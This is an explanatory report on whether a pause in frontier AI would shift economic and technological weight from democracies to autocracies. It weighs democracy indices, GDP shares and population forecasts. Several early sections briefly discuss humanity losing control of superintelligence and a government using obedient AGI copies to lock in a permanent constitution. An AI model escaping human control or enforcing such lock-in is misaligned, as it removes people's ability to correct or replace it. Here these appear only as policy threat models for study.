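# Forecasts of the economic and technological weight of democracies and autocracies during a pause in frontier AI

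## Why the balance between democracies and autocracies matters to an AI pause

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, build them by training very large neural networks in data centres full of specialised chips. A pause is a deliberate halt or cap on making frontier AI more capable, by one country or several. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Most people who favour a pause want time for safety research. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI systems much more capable than humans would stay under human control, and some researchers think losing control could lead to human extinction.

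In a unilateral pause, one country or bloc stops while its rivals continue. In a coordinated pause, the leading AI powers agree to stop and check that the others have stopped too. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's review of a 2023 debate among forecasters, activists and others worried about AI, gives a simple argument against pausing alone: if America stops and China does not, the situation afterwards will be the same as before, except that China will have caught up. The participants in the debate could not agree on what "pause" meant, and proposals still range from a stop of a few months to treaties lasting decades.

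In 2026 much of the discussion turned to "pacing", which is milder than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes slowing the improvement of AI models without halting their training. He wants companies to admit outside evaluators first. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and finally democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. Until that last stage succeeds, the plan would restrain only the democracies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power that companies spend on it, while continuing to put AI to use. A tight enough cap amounts to a pause, and a loose one raises the same question about rivals, though less acutely.

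### The argument in five steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Written out in full, the argument behind that remark runs as follows:

1. A pause takes time.
2. The relative capability of states moves during that time.
3. It moves towards autocracies, that is, states without free and fair multiparty elections.
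4. Whoever is stronger when development resumes has more influence over the outcome, including what people use advanced AI for.
5. Autocratic influence over advanced AI would be worse than democratic influence.

The sections below test steps 2 and 3, which are empirical, and examine step 4. They take step 5 as given.

Relative capability can change during a pause for two reasons. The first is slow trends, such as population ageing, economic growth and power station construction. A pause in AI research barely affects their pace, and they would continue even if everyone fully complied with a coordinated pause. They matter to a pause only because it delays more advanced AI until a time when the relative weight of states will be different. The second reason is that a developer behind the frontier gains on a leader that has stopped. How much it gains depends on who has stopped and how completely.

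Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because the balance could also shift towards democracies. Parrack argues that the United States has little to fear from going slower, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times the computing capacity, with a research lead of a few months second. The United States could match China's research effort with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and practical applications of AI. This argument holds only while the gap in chips lasts, which depends on how well export controls work and how fast China's chip industry grows.

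### Carlsmith on ceding ground

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he wants governments to be able to slow AI down when safety requires it, and that even a few extra years could be valuable. But he counts the loss of democracies' lead among the ways restraint could do more harm than good. At the extreme, he writes, authoritarian states might use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

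Carlsmith describes several ways democracies could lose their lead. They might regulate their own companies while authoritarian states leave theirs alone, or an international agreement might give authoritarian states time to catch up. A less obvious risk is that the United States could lose its lead in methods through the procedure for ending a pause safely. Somebody has to judge whether the next model is safe enough to build, and judging this properly may require detailed knowledge of how its developers would build it. If an international body makes that judgement and some of its staff come from China, the American government will assume that the secrets leak.

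A pause need not have this effect. Carlsmith notes that a regime could in principle "simply freeze everyone in their existing place", though he would not be surprised if democracies lost some or all of their lead because of restraint in practice. Even if AI models were frozen perfectly, economies, populations and perhaps chip production would keep changing. Such a freeze would also be hard to negotiate because it would favour the country in the lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

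A leader can pause alone without falling behind if it stops only for as long as its lead lasts, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". *Pause For Thought* gives the example that if the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years away, the West can stop for just under two years and still finish first. But nobody knows the exact size of the lead, and Carlsmith calculates that even a rival with far less computing power might catch up with a stopped leader within a few years.

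How much lost ground would be too much depends on what the pause achieves. Carlsmith illustrates this with invented probabilities for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. If one country rushes to build it and the other holds back, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction and a 50 per cent chance of a world order shaped by the country that rushed. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 per cent, and the world order that otherwise results lies between the two countries' preferences. Suppose a country deciding whether to rush values extinction at 0, a world order of its own making at 1, and the in-between order at *m*. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 to it and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × *m*, so restraint is better if *m* is greater than 5/9, or about 0.56.

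Any relative weight that democracies lose during a pause affects this calculation through *m*. If the pause leaves the rival much stronger, the eventual order moves towards the rival's preferences and *m* falls. A small shift would matter little beside a 40-point drop in the risk of extinction, but a large one could make pausing the worse choice. People who think extinction is far less likely would reject a pause over a much smaller shift. Carlsmith's numbers also favour rushing if the rival will rush whatever happens, because he assigns a 60 per cent chance of extinction to the case where the rival gets there first.

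Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have often been unwilling to admit this trade-off. Some doubt that permanent authoritarianism could be remotely as bad as extinction, and others doubt that any government, democratic or not, could control superintelligence. He does not try to rank the two dangers but is sceptical that anyone can safely ignore the risk of permanent authoritarianism.

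### What a lead might be worth

Step 4 supposes that the stronger side would gain influence, but how much depends on what advanced AI turns out to be like. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what experts expect on this question. Under the dominance doctrine, the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to neutralise the defences of every other state. Its proponents expect that once AI systems do most AI research, the pace of progress will depend on the quality of those systems. The leader's systems are better, so they improve faster, and even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then applies its AI to weapons, cyberattacks and industrial production. On this view, if a pause put a different state ahead, even by a few months, it could change which state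 gains the decisive advantage.

Amadori and colleagues also describe two other doctrines. People who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence have little reason to care which government built it. Others expect AI to take over a large share of human work without overturning economics or geopolitics, so in their view a state's influence should depend on its general weight in the world, much as it does now. In a May 2026 policy paper on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic claims that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it, which would not require a decisive advantage.

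There are good reasons to doubt the strongest version of this argument. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, acknowledge that AI may never make it technically possible to shift the balance of power dramatically. They add that America's adversaries might still become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they believed in such a shift and felt threatened enough, so a visible lead carries its own dangers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what "leading in AI" means: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks why writers treat AI models as decisive and give little attention to manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent. If these factors remain important, a forecast of relative capability has to cover them as well as the models.

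### Why longtermists care

Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. But the far future is usually hard to influence, because the effects of present actions tend to fade over centuries. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can, might be an exception.

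MacAskill describes how a government could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build police and military AI systems that obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy it, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals. In the past, rulers have died and been replaced by successors with different values. A dictator's constitution enforced this way would not depend on anyone's lifespan, and might last as long as civilisation.

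A change in the relative weight of democracies and autocracies could have very long-lasting effects even if no country ever gained a decisive advantage. MacAskill notes that a country could lock in its institutions at home, and that they could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of global power. He is not confident that any of this will happen, but he judges it likely enough to matter. As an example of an event that could change the expected value of the very long run, he cites whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power.

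Concern for the far future can also be a reason to wait. Carlsmith assumes a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, permanently ruins civilisation. In a simple model, a pause benefits the long-run future if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least the first few years. If he is right, delay in itself does little harm to the long-run future, and the longtermist case against a pause rests mainly on side effects such as a shift of power towards autocracies.

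### Measuring relative weight

Relative weight is a bloc's share of a world total, such as output, research spending or computing capacity. A bloc can grow and still lose weight if other countries grow faster. Suppose democracies hold 60 per cent of some total and grow by 2 per cent a year, while autocracies hold 40 per cent and grow by 4 per cent. After two years the democratic share is still just above 59 per cent. After ten years it has fallen to about 55 per cent, even though democratic capability has risen by 22 per cent. A difference in growth of that size therefore matters much more during a long pause than during a short one.

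For economic output, the share also depends on how one converts currencies. Market exchange rates convert output at the going price of one currency in another. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for differences in price levels, so that the same goods count for the same amount wherever people produce them. In a hypothetical world of two countries, A produces 20 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year and B produces 70 trillion crowns' worth. A dollar buys 7 crowns on the currency market, so B's output is worth 10 trillion dollars, one third of the world total. But prices are lower in B, where 3.5 crowns buy what a dollar buys in A. At that rate, B's output is worth 20 trillion dollars and its share is one half.

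The more useful figure depends on what a government wants to buy. It pays world prices for imported chips and chipmaking machines, so market exchange rates are the better guide to how much of these it can afford. It pays its own engineers, builders and soldiers at domestic prices, which PPP reflects more closely. Market rates also move for reasons unrelated to production. If the crown fell from 7 to 8 to the dollar, B's share at market exchange rates would drop from 33 to 30 per cent even if its output stayed the same.

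### Which democracies and which autocracies

Writers on AI often say "democracies" and "autocracies" when they mean the United States and China. Anthropic's policy paper opens by saying that democracies must lead, then offers two scenarios that cover only those two countries. The habit has some basis, since Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Amodei describes China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. But a contest between two countries can have a different outcome from a contest between two blocs.

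The democratic side includes much more than the United States. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's paper, names Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as the companies behind the democracies' lead in hardware. Only Nvidia is American. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, and ASML builds the machines needed to make them in the Netherlands. South Korea supplies much of the memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the materials and tools. Counting Europe, Japan and South Korea adds several large economies to the democratic total, but also some of the world's oldest populations.

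India has more than a sixth of the world's population, and whether it counts as a democracy or an autocracy is open to dispute. Several bodies classify regimes, including the V-Dem Institute, whose yearly ratings many researchers use. Russia is an autocracy with a vast nuclear arsenal but a small role in frontier AI. The Gulf states are also autocracies. They have money and energy for data centres but rely heavily on American chips, so the US government keeps considerable control over the supply of computing capacity there.

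The United States is also not guaranteed to remain a democracy throughout a pause. In his January essay, quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, Amodei warns that the AI tools democracies need against autocracies could also "be turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries".

Another weakness of adding states together is that no one controls a bloc's combined resources. Parrack considers the possibility that China might pool its computing capacity while American companies went on competing with one another. The problem is greater for a bloc that includes the United States, Japan and the European Union, because it has no common government to direct its chips, money or researchers. It also applies to the autocracies, since China, Russia and Saudi Arabia have no common AI programme.

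## How the classification of states changes the totals

The democratic share of world output is the combined gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year) of the world's democracies, divided by the world total. The GDP figures are fairly straightforward once one has chosen between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP). Deciding which states are democracies is much harder, because experts disagree about some very large economies, each of which affects the total more than dozens of small states with undisputed status.

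### Four indices and where they draw the line

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives V-Dem's ratings for the end of 2025. V-Dem combines the answers of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts into indices from 0 to 1, each with a margin of uncertainty. The Electoral Democracy Index covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, freedom of expression and association, and whether elected officials really hold power. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law, civil liberties, and the ability of courts and the legislature to restrain the executive.

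A companion scheme called Regimes of the World uses these scores to sort states into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. To count as a democracy, a state needs more than 0.5 on the electoral index and multiparty elections that are free and fair in practice. To count as a liberal democracy, it also needs, among other things, more than 0.8 on the liberal component, which covers civil liberties and restraints on the executive.

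The United States now scores 0.74 on the electoral index and 0.75 on the liberal component, and has therefore lost its V-Dem classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem still counts it as a democracy because its electoral score is well above the threshold for democracy, and Nord and colleagues mark it as a borderline case that might still belong in the liberal group. India scores 0.38 on the electoral index, which makes it an electoral autocracy in V-Dem's classification even allowing for the margin of uncertainty.

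Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100 and rates each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Many writers treat "Free" as shorthand for a working democracy, although the ratings measure freedom rather than democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of the company that publishes *The Economist*, scores each country out of 10 based on its elections, its civil liberties, how well its government functions, how many people take part in politics and how strongly its political culture supports democracy.

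The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, compiles the Polity scores, which run from −10 to 10. They measure how a state chooses its leader, what limits the leader's power and how open political competition is, but largely leave out civil liberties. The regular series ends in 2018, when the United States and India were both above the threshold for a democracy. The centre has since updated the American score, which fell just below the threshold at the end of 2020 and rose back above it in 2021. In 2025 the centre announced that it no longer considered the United States a democracy.

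| Index | Line for a democracy | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Above 0.5 on the electoral index, with free and fair elections | Electoral democracy | Electoral autocracy |
| Freedom House | No exact equivalent; "Free" is the usual stand-in | Free | Partly Free since 2021 |
| EIU | Above 6 out of 10 | Flawed democracy (2024) | Flawed democracy (2024) |
| Polity | 6 or more | Below the line (2025) | Democracy (2018) |

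The share of the world's people who live in democracies depends heavily on the index used. By V-Dem's classification, 74 per cent, about 6 billion people, live in autocracies. The other 26 per cent live in democracies, including 7 per cent, about 600 million, in liberal democracies. Voronoi's *Mapping Political Regimes and Resource Dependence*, which uses the EIU's categories for 2021 to 2023, puts 46 per cent in full or flawed democracies. India's classification accounts for most of the gap.

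### The democratic share of output in 2026

People in democracies are much richer on average, so the democratic share of output is far larger than the democratic share of population. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates world GDP in 2026 at about 128 trillion dollars at market exchange rates. The 87 countries that V-Dem classes as democracies produce 82.4 trillion dollars, or 64.4 per cent. The United States, which is not among V-Dem's 31 liberal democracies, produces 32.6 trillion, more than all 31 together. At purchasing power parity (PPP), the 87 democracies produce 48.0 per cent of the world total.

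The table shows what happens to these shares when one moves a single country across the line. Each row starts again from V-Dem's list.

| Countries counted | Share at market exchange rates | Share at PPP |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's democracies | 64.4% | 48.0% |
| The same, with India added | 67.6% | 56.6% |
| The same, with the United States removed | 38.9% | 33.5% |
| V-Dem's liberal democracies only | 25.1% | 19.6% |

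India adds 3.2 points to the democracies' share of world output at market exchange rates but 8.6 points at PPP, because its prices are low. Whether democracies produce more or less than half of world output at PPP therefore depends on how India is classified. Its classification also accounts for most of the difference between V-Dem's total and the EIU's. Voronoi gives full and flawed democracies 60 per cent of output at PPP and 70 per cent at market exchange rates.

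Removing the United States from the democracies lowers their share of world output by 25.5 percentage points at market exchange rates. V-Dem no longer counts the country as a liberal democracy. If it did, liberal democracies would produce about 51 per cent of world output instead of 25.

These jumps are large compared with the effect of growth. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts that growth at market exchange rates will slow from 2.6 per cent in 2026 to 2.4 per cent in 2031 for the world economy, and from 1.8 to 1.5 per cent for the advanced economies. If democracies grow by 1.7 per cent a year and the world by 2.5 per cent, the democratic share falls by just under 5 points in ten years, from 64.4 per cent to about 59.5 per cent (64.4 × (1.017 ÷ 1.025)¹⁰). This probably overstates the loss, since V-Dem's democracies also include some poorer countries, such as Ghana and the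 Dominican Republic, that have room to grow faster.

At market exchange rates, reclassifying India changes democracies' share of world output by as much as six or seven years of growth at these rates would. Reclassifying the United States changes it by more than sixty years of growth would. At PPP, reclassifying India changes the share by 8.6 percentage points, which is more than a decade of growth would change it. Even if democracies grew 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the world, their share would fall by between 6 and 7 points in ten years.

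During a two-year pause, growth at the rates assumed above would move the democratic share by about one percentage point, which is less than the uncertainty in the classification. Nord and colleagues identify 13 countries classed as democracies that might be autocracies, including Malaysia and Nigeria, and eight classed as autocracies that might be democracies, including Mexico and Indonesia. Counting all the doubtful cases as autocracies gives a democratic share of 63 per cent at market exchange rates, and counting them all as democracies gives 67 per cent. At PPP the range is 46 to 52 per cent, so these cases too could decide which side has the majority.

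Reclassifying a country does not change its capabilities, however. If the United States became an autocracy, the democratic share would drop by 25 points, even though no factories or laboratories had moved and China was no stronger than before. The democratic share of AI chips would drop even more, since most of them are in the United States. People who oppose a pause on these grounds usually worry that today's autocracies will gain on today's democracies. Testing this concern requires keeping the list of democracies fixed and letting only the economies change. The risk that a leading democracy stops being one is separate, and it exists with or without a pause.

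### The GDP-weighted democracy score

A yes-or-no classification treats Denmark and Nigeria alike, and a country can cross the line after a tiny change in its score. A GDP-weighted democracy score avoids both problems by giving every country partial credit:

D = Σ sᵢ × dᵢ

Here sᵢ is country *i*'s share of world GDP, dᵢ is its democracy score, and Σ means the sum over all countries. If every dollar of output came from countries scoring 0.8, D would be 0.8.

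D can change because countries grow at different rates or because their regimes change. The following formula separates the two exactly:

ΔD = Σ (average dᵢ) × Δsᵢ + Σ (average sᵢ) × Δdᵢ

Here Δ is the change between two dates, and each average is the mean of the values at those dates. The first sum is the part due to growth differences, and the second is the part due to regime change.

In a world of two countries, A has 60 per cent of output and a democracy score of 0.8, and B has 40 per cent and a score of 0.1, so D, the average score weighted by output, is 0.52. Ten years later A's share has fallen to 55 per cent and its score to 0.7, B's score is unchanged, and D is 0.43. Most of the fall of 0.09 comes from A becoming less democratic, which accounts for 0.0575 (A's average share of 0.575 × the 0.1 drop in its score). Differences in growth account for the other 0.0325 (A's average score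 of 0.75 × the 0.05 of output share it lost, less B's score of 0.1 × the 0.05 it gained).

Using the Liberal Democracy Index for the scores, Nord and colleagues find that the real-world figure peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has since fallen by over 36 per cent, to about 0.38. They attribute the sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 to the United States, whose score fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates and about 15 per cent at PPP, so under the formula its fall of 0.18 lowers D by about 0.046 or 0.026 respectively. This one-year drop accounts for between an eighth and a fifth of the decline since 2000.

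Before 2025, growth seems to have mattered more than regime change. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will the Shifting Economic Power Balance Topple Democracy?* combines GDP at PPP with a V-Dem measure of how far voters, courts, parliaments and the media can hold a government to account, in a score that runs to 2022. The score rose in the late 1970s and 1980s as Western economies outgrew the Soviet Union, and rose further when Eastern Europe democratised. It has fallen since 1999, which the article attributes mainly to economic growth in non-democratic states such as China. Under Polity's categories, democracies' share of GDP at market exchange rates also rises from 1980 to about 2000 and then falls, largely because of China.

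INSEAD Knowledge also reports that the score fell by 65 per cent from its peak, or by 40 per cent without China and the United States. The second figure is good evidence that those two countries don't account for the whole decline. But the percentages mean little, because zero on the accountability measure is the average rather than a natural minimum. A fall from 0.20 to 0.07 is a drop of 65 per cent, but adding 1 to every score would make it a drop of 11 per cent. These figures are therefore not comparable with V-Dem's 36 per cent.

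The choice of currency conversion affects D too. With V-Dem's 2025 scores and the IMF's GDP figures for the 22 largest economies, D comes to about 0.47 at market exchange rates and 0.38 at PPP. Two analysts who agree about every country's politics could therefore get values of D that differ by almost half the amount D has fallen since 2000.

Growth shifts shares slowly and fairly predictably, but a large country's regime can change during a short pause. The United States dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179 countries in one year. Nord and colleagues calculate that a similar decline took more than four years in Hungary and about a decade in India. The American drop does not yet include any change in the quality of elections (V-Dem Institute, 2026). V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when a country holds them, so the congressional elections of November 2026 will affect the next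 set of scores.

### Objections to expert ratings

V-Dem's scores depend heavily on expert judgement, because nobody can directly count things like media freedom. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2023 that most evidence of a worldwide democratic decline comes from such ratings. They looked at more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little change. They suggested that experts might have become gloomier because of what they read in the news. V-Dem researchers replied that elected leaders often weaken courts and the press in ways that election results don't show, and that they saw little sign of experts becoming harsher over time.

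Advisers to the Indian government raised a related objection in 2022, that a handful of anonymous experts could determine a country's score. V-Dem responds that its statistical model allows for some experts being stricter than others, and that 61 per cent of its experts live in or come from the main country they rate. The rival indices only partly support its verdict on India. Freedom House also lowered India's rating, but the EIU still counts it as a democracy. V-Dem's finding that India has become less democratic is therefore easier to defend than its classification of India as an autocracy.

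Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, criticize the project's 2026 report in a commentary included in it. They defend the data but say that the report overstates the global decline in democracy and pays too little attention to uncertainty. They prefer to count every country equally. On that basis, the average liberal democracy score barely changed, from 0.374 in 2024 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. The political scientist Daniel Treisman similarly found, in a 2023 paper that INSEAD Knowledge discusses, that the proportion of countries that are democracies had fallen only slightly since the early 2000s.

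Nord and colleagues answer that progress in small countries does not make up for decline in large ones. They are clearly right when the question is economic weight. Fiji became a democracy in 2023, but it produces about 0.005 per cent of world output. An average that counts Fiji and the United States equally is useful for studying how regimes change, but it cannot show whether democracies or autocracies could build more data centres.

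The commentary's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the breakpoints between regime types are arbitrary because the underlying scores are continuous. Nigeria, with an electoral score of 0.50, counts as a democracy, while Mexico, with 0.47, does not, even though each score's margin of uncertainty is larger than the gap between them. V-Dem's steering committee has endorsed only the main indices, not the Regimes of the World categories. This objection is a good reason to give a range for the democratic share and to prefer the GDP-weighted score when following changes over time.

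These objections make little difference to the totals unless they change how a large economy is classified. An expert panel could misclassify forty small states without changing the democratic share of output by more than one or two percentage points. Misclassifying India would change it far more, especially if output is measured at purchasing power parity (PPP).

### Earlier forecasts of the democratic share

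In *The End of the Democratic Century*, Mounk and Foa (2018) tracked the share of world income produced by a fixed group of countries, the democracies of North America, western Europe, Australasia and Japan that allied against the Soviet Union. This group had produced most of the world's income since the 1890s, but its share had recently fallen below half. Citing IMF forecasts, Mounk and Foa expected the share to fall to a third within a decade.

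Eight years later, they look almost exactly right at PPP. The same group now produces about 34 per cent of world output at PPP, but still about 53 per cent at market exchange rates. The list of countries is fixed, so regime change cannot affect either figure, and the decline at PPP comes entirely from the group growing more slowly than the rest of the world.

Mounk and Foa also expected the countries that Freedom House rates Not Free to overtake the Western group by about 2023. Those countries' share of world income had risen from 12 per cent in 1990 to 33 per cent in 2018. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia now produce 24 per cent of world output at PPP. Other Not Free countries, such as Turkey, Egypt, Vietnam and Iran, bring the total to roughly a third, which is about level with the Western group. If they have overtaken it at all, they did so later than Mounk and Foa expected.

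The Western group is also a poor proxy for all democracies. It leaves out countries such as South Korea, Taiwan, Poland and Brazil, so it produces only 34 per cent of output at PPP, compared with 48 per cent for V-Dem's democracies. Mounk and Foa acknowledged that regime change could overturn their forecast, since democratic reform in China would by itself reverse the trend. Adding China to V-Dem's democracies would raise their share at PPP from 48 to 68 per cent.

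According to Democracy Digest (2020), Bloomberg economists Tom Orlik and Bjorn Van Roye projected the output of 39 countries to 2050 by adding up the contributions of labour, capital and productivity. They found that "free" societies, as Freedom House defines them, produced 86 per cent of output in 2000 and would produce about 60 per cent in 2050. A steady decline would put the share at about 72 per cent in 2026. Countries rated Free now produce a little over 60 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, so the share already seems close to the level forecast for 2050.

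That comparison is rough, because Bloomberg's 39 countries leave out most of the world's smaller states. India's reclassification has also affected it. Freedom House rated India Free when the forecast appeared in November 2020, but lowered it to Partly Free four months later. Counting India as Free would add about 3 points to the Free countries' share today and much more in 2050, since most forecasters expect India to keep growing faster than the rich democracies. Without India, the projected share for 2050 would be well below 60 per cent, even if every growth forecast behind it proved correct.

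## Population decline and ageing on both sides

Long-range forecasts of output, such as Bloomberg's for 2050, start from the number of people available to work. That number changes slowly, and demographers can predict most of it 15 to 20 years ahead. China's working-age population is shrinking, which counts against the claim that time favours autocracies. But many democracies are ageing too, and some will lose workers faster than China.

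### How a population forecast works

Demographers divide a population by age and sex and carry each group forward one year at a time. The number of 40-year-olds next year is this year's number of 39-year-olds, minus those who die, plus net migration (arrivals minus departures) at that age:

N(a + 1, t + 1) = N(a, t) × (1 − d) + M

Here N is the number of people of age *a* in year *t*, d is the share of them who die during the year, and M is net migration. Demographers estimate births by multiplying the number of women of each age by the birth rate at that age. Adding up the birth rates for all ages gives the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current rates. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself.

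The United Nations (UN) defines working age as 15 to 64. A child born in 2027 will not reach that range until 2042, so everyone who will be of working age in 2041 is already alive. In 2046, only five of the group's 50 birth years will fall after 2026. Conversable Economist (2026) notes that every native-born person in the United States who will be 25 or over in 2050 has already been born. Few people die before 65 in most large economies, and death rates usually change slowly. Migration can change much faster, and it causes most of the short-term errors in population forecasts.

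The total dependency ratio is the number of children under 15 and people over 64 per 100 people of working age (15 to 64). The old-age dependency ratio includes only the people over 64. A high ratio means each worker supports more people, which leaves less for investment, research or defence.

### China

China had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The population fell by 3.39 million to 1,404.89 million. Asia Society's *China 5* gives an estimated total fertility rate of 0.96, less than half the replacement level. BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) reports 14.7 million births in 2019. The number of Chinese turning 15 in 2040 will therefore be little more than half the number in 2034.

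The central forecast in the United Nations' newest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, is that China will lose 204 million people between 2024 and 2054, and more than half its population by 2100. China's working-age population grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1980 to 2010. *Peak China*, a 2023 Brookings commentary that draws on work at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, projected that it would shrink by 0.9 per cent a year until 2050. The UN's 2024 figures imply a slightly faster decline of about 1.1 per cent a year.

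China's working-age population will shrink much faster after 2030 than before. World Trade Scanner's *India vs. China Working Age Populations (2024–2050)* (2025) reproduces UN figures of 984 million people of working age in 2024, 972 million in 2030, 859 million in 2040 and 745 million in 2050. That is a loss of about 0.2 per cent a year until 2030 and 1.3 per cent a year over the following two decades. Births surged in China after the famine of 1959 to 1961, and the people born in that boom start turning 65 in the late 2020s.

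China's own statistics already look worse because they count only people aged 16 to 59 as working-age. BOFIT reports that this group shrank by 6.6 million, or 0.8 per cent, to 851 million in 2025. The baby-boom generation has been ageing out of it since about 2022.

The UN's long-range population figures assume that fertility will recover in countries whose populations have already peaked, with the average rising gradually to 1.4 children per woman by 2100. The UN bases this on 39 countries where fertility fell below 2 and then rose for at least ten years. If fertility instead stayed at its 2023 level, the average in 2100 would be a quarter of a child lower.

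Zhai and Lee, economists at AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia, suggest in *Prospects for China's Long-Term Growth amidst Population Aging* (2023) that the UN may have been too optimistic in assuming at the time that China's fertility would recover to 1.39 births per woman by 2050. Fertility has kept falling in most of China's neighbours as incomes have risen, and it kept falling in China after the government relaxed the one-child policy. Zhai and Lee also cite the "low-fertility trap" hypothesis of Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues, who argued in 2006 that very low fertility sustains itself and observed that no country had recovered after falling below 1.5. The 39 countries that the UN relies on only needed fertility to have fallen below 2 to be included, so they may be a poor guide to China, where it is now below 1.

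Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) extends this pessimism to the whole world. The energy consultancy thinks world population could peak at 8.9 billion by 2053, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

These disagreements matter little for the workforce of the next 20 years. If China had one million fewer births than the UN projects in every year from 2024 onwards, only two of the smaller birth cohorts would have reached working age by 2040, and the working-age population would be 0.2 per cent below the UN's projection. By 2050 the shortfall would be 12 million people, or 1.6 per cent.

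Low fertility helps slightly at first, because there are fewer children to support. China's total dependency ratio is about 45, and the UN projects that it will fall to 44 in 2030, then rise to 69 in 2050. Japan's is already 70.

### The United States, Europe and the rest of Asia

The table uses UN projections published in the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training's *Working age population, 15-64 years old* (2026). The dependency ratios follow from each population's working-age share.

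| Country | Aged 15–64 in 2023 (millions) | 2030 | 2050 | Change, 2023–2050 | Dependency ratio, 2023 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 983 | 972 | 745 | −24% | 45 | 69 |
| Russia | 96 | 93 | 82 | −14% | 52 | 65 |
| India | 978 | 1,053 | 1,134 | +16% | 47 | 48 |
| United States | 223 | 225 | 232 | +4% | 54 | 64 |
| Japan | 73 | 70 | 54 | −26% | 70 | 95 |
| South Korea | 37 | 34 | 24 | −35% | 41 | 90 |
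| Germany | 54 | 50 | 44 | −17% | 58 | 77 |
| France | 41 | 41 | 39 | −5% | 63 | 76 |
| Italy | 38 | 35 | 27 | −28% | 57 | 91 |

South Korea, Italy and Japan all lose a larger share of their workers than China does. South Korea's fertility rate was below 0.75 children per woman in 2024, one of the lowest in the world. Taiwan's is also below one, and deaths there have outnumbered births since 2020. Germany, France, Italy and Sweden together have about half the European Union's population, and their combined working-age population falls by 16 per cent by 2050, a slightly larger decline than Russia's.

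India's working-age population keeps growing until the late 2040s and then levels off. Its fertility rate is already about two children per woman and, according to PRB, an American research organisation, has fallen in every state since 2005–2006.

The United States and India are the only countries in the table whose workforces grow, and American growth depends on immigration. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) puts American fertility at 1.58 births per woman in 2026 and projects that deaths will exceed births from 2030. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026) attributes more than all of the country's population growth over the next 30 years to immigrants.

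Recent policy has sharply reduced immigration to the United States. In January 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected net immigration of 1.6 million in 2026. A year later it had cut the figure to 570,000, mainly because of the Trump administration's actions. Fortune (2026) reports that the office's revised outlook for the next decade has 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans, about 1 per cent of the total.

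Even the lower forecast now looks too high. Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026) finds that more people left the United States than arrived in 2025, and that this will probably happen again in 2026. *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (Gooding, 2026) puts the net loss from migration in 2026 at between 340,000 and 890,000 people. At the midpoint, the American population would shrink for the first time in at least half a century.

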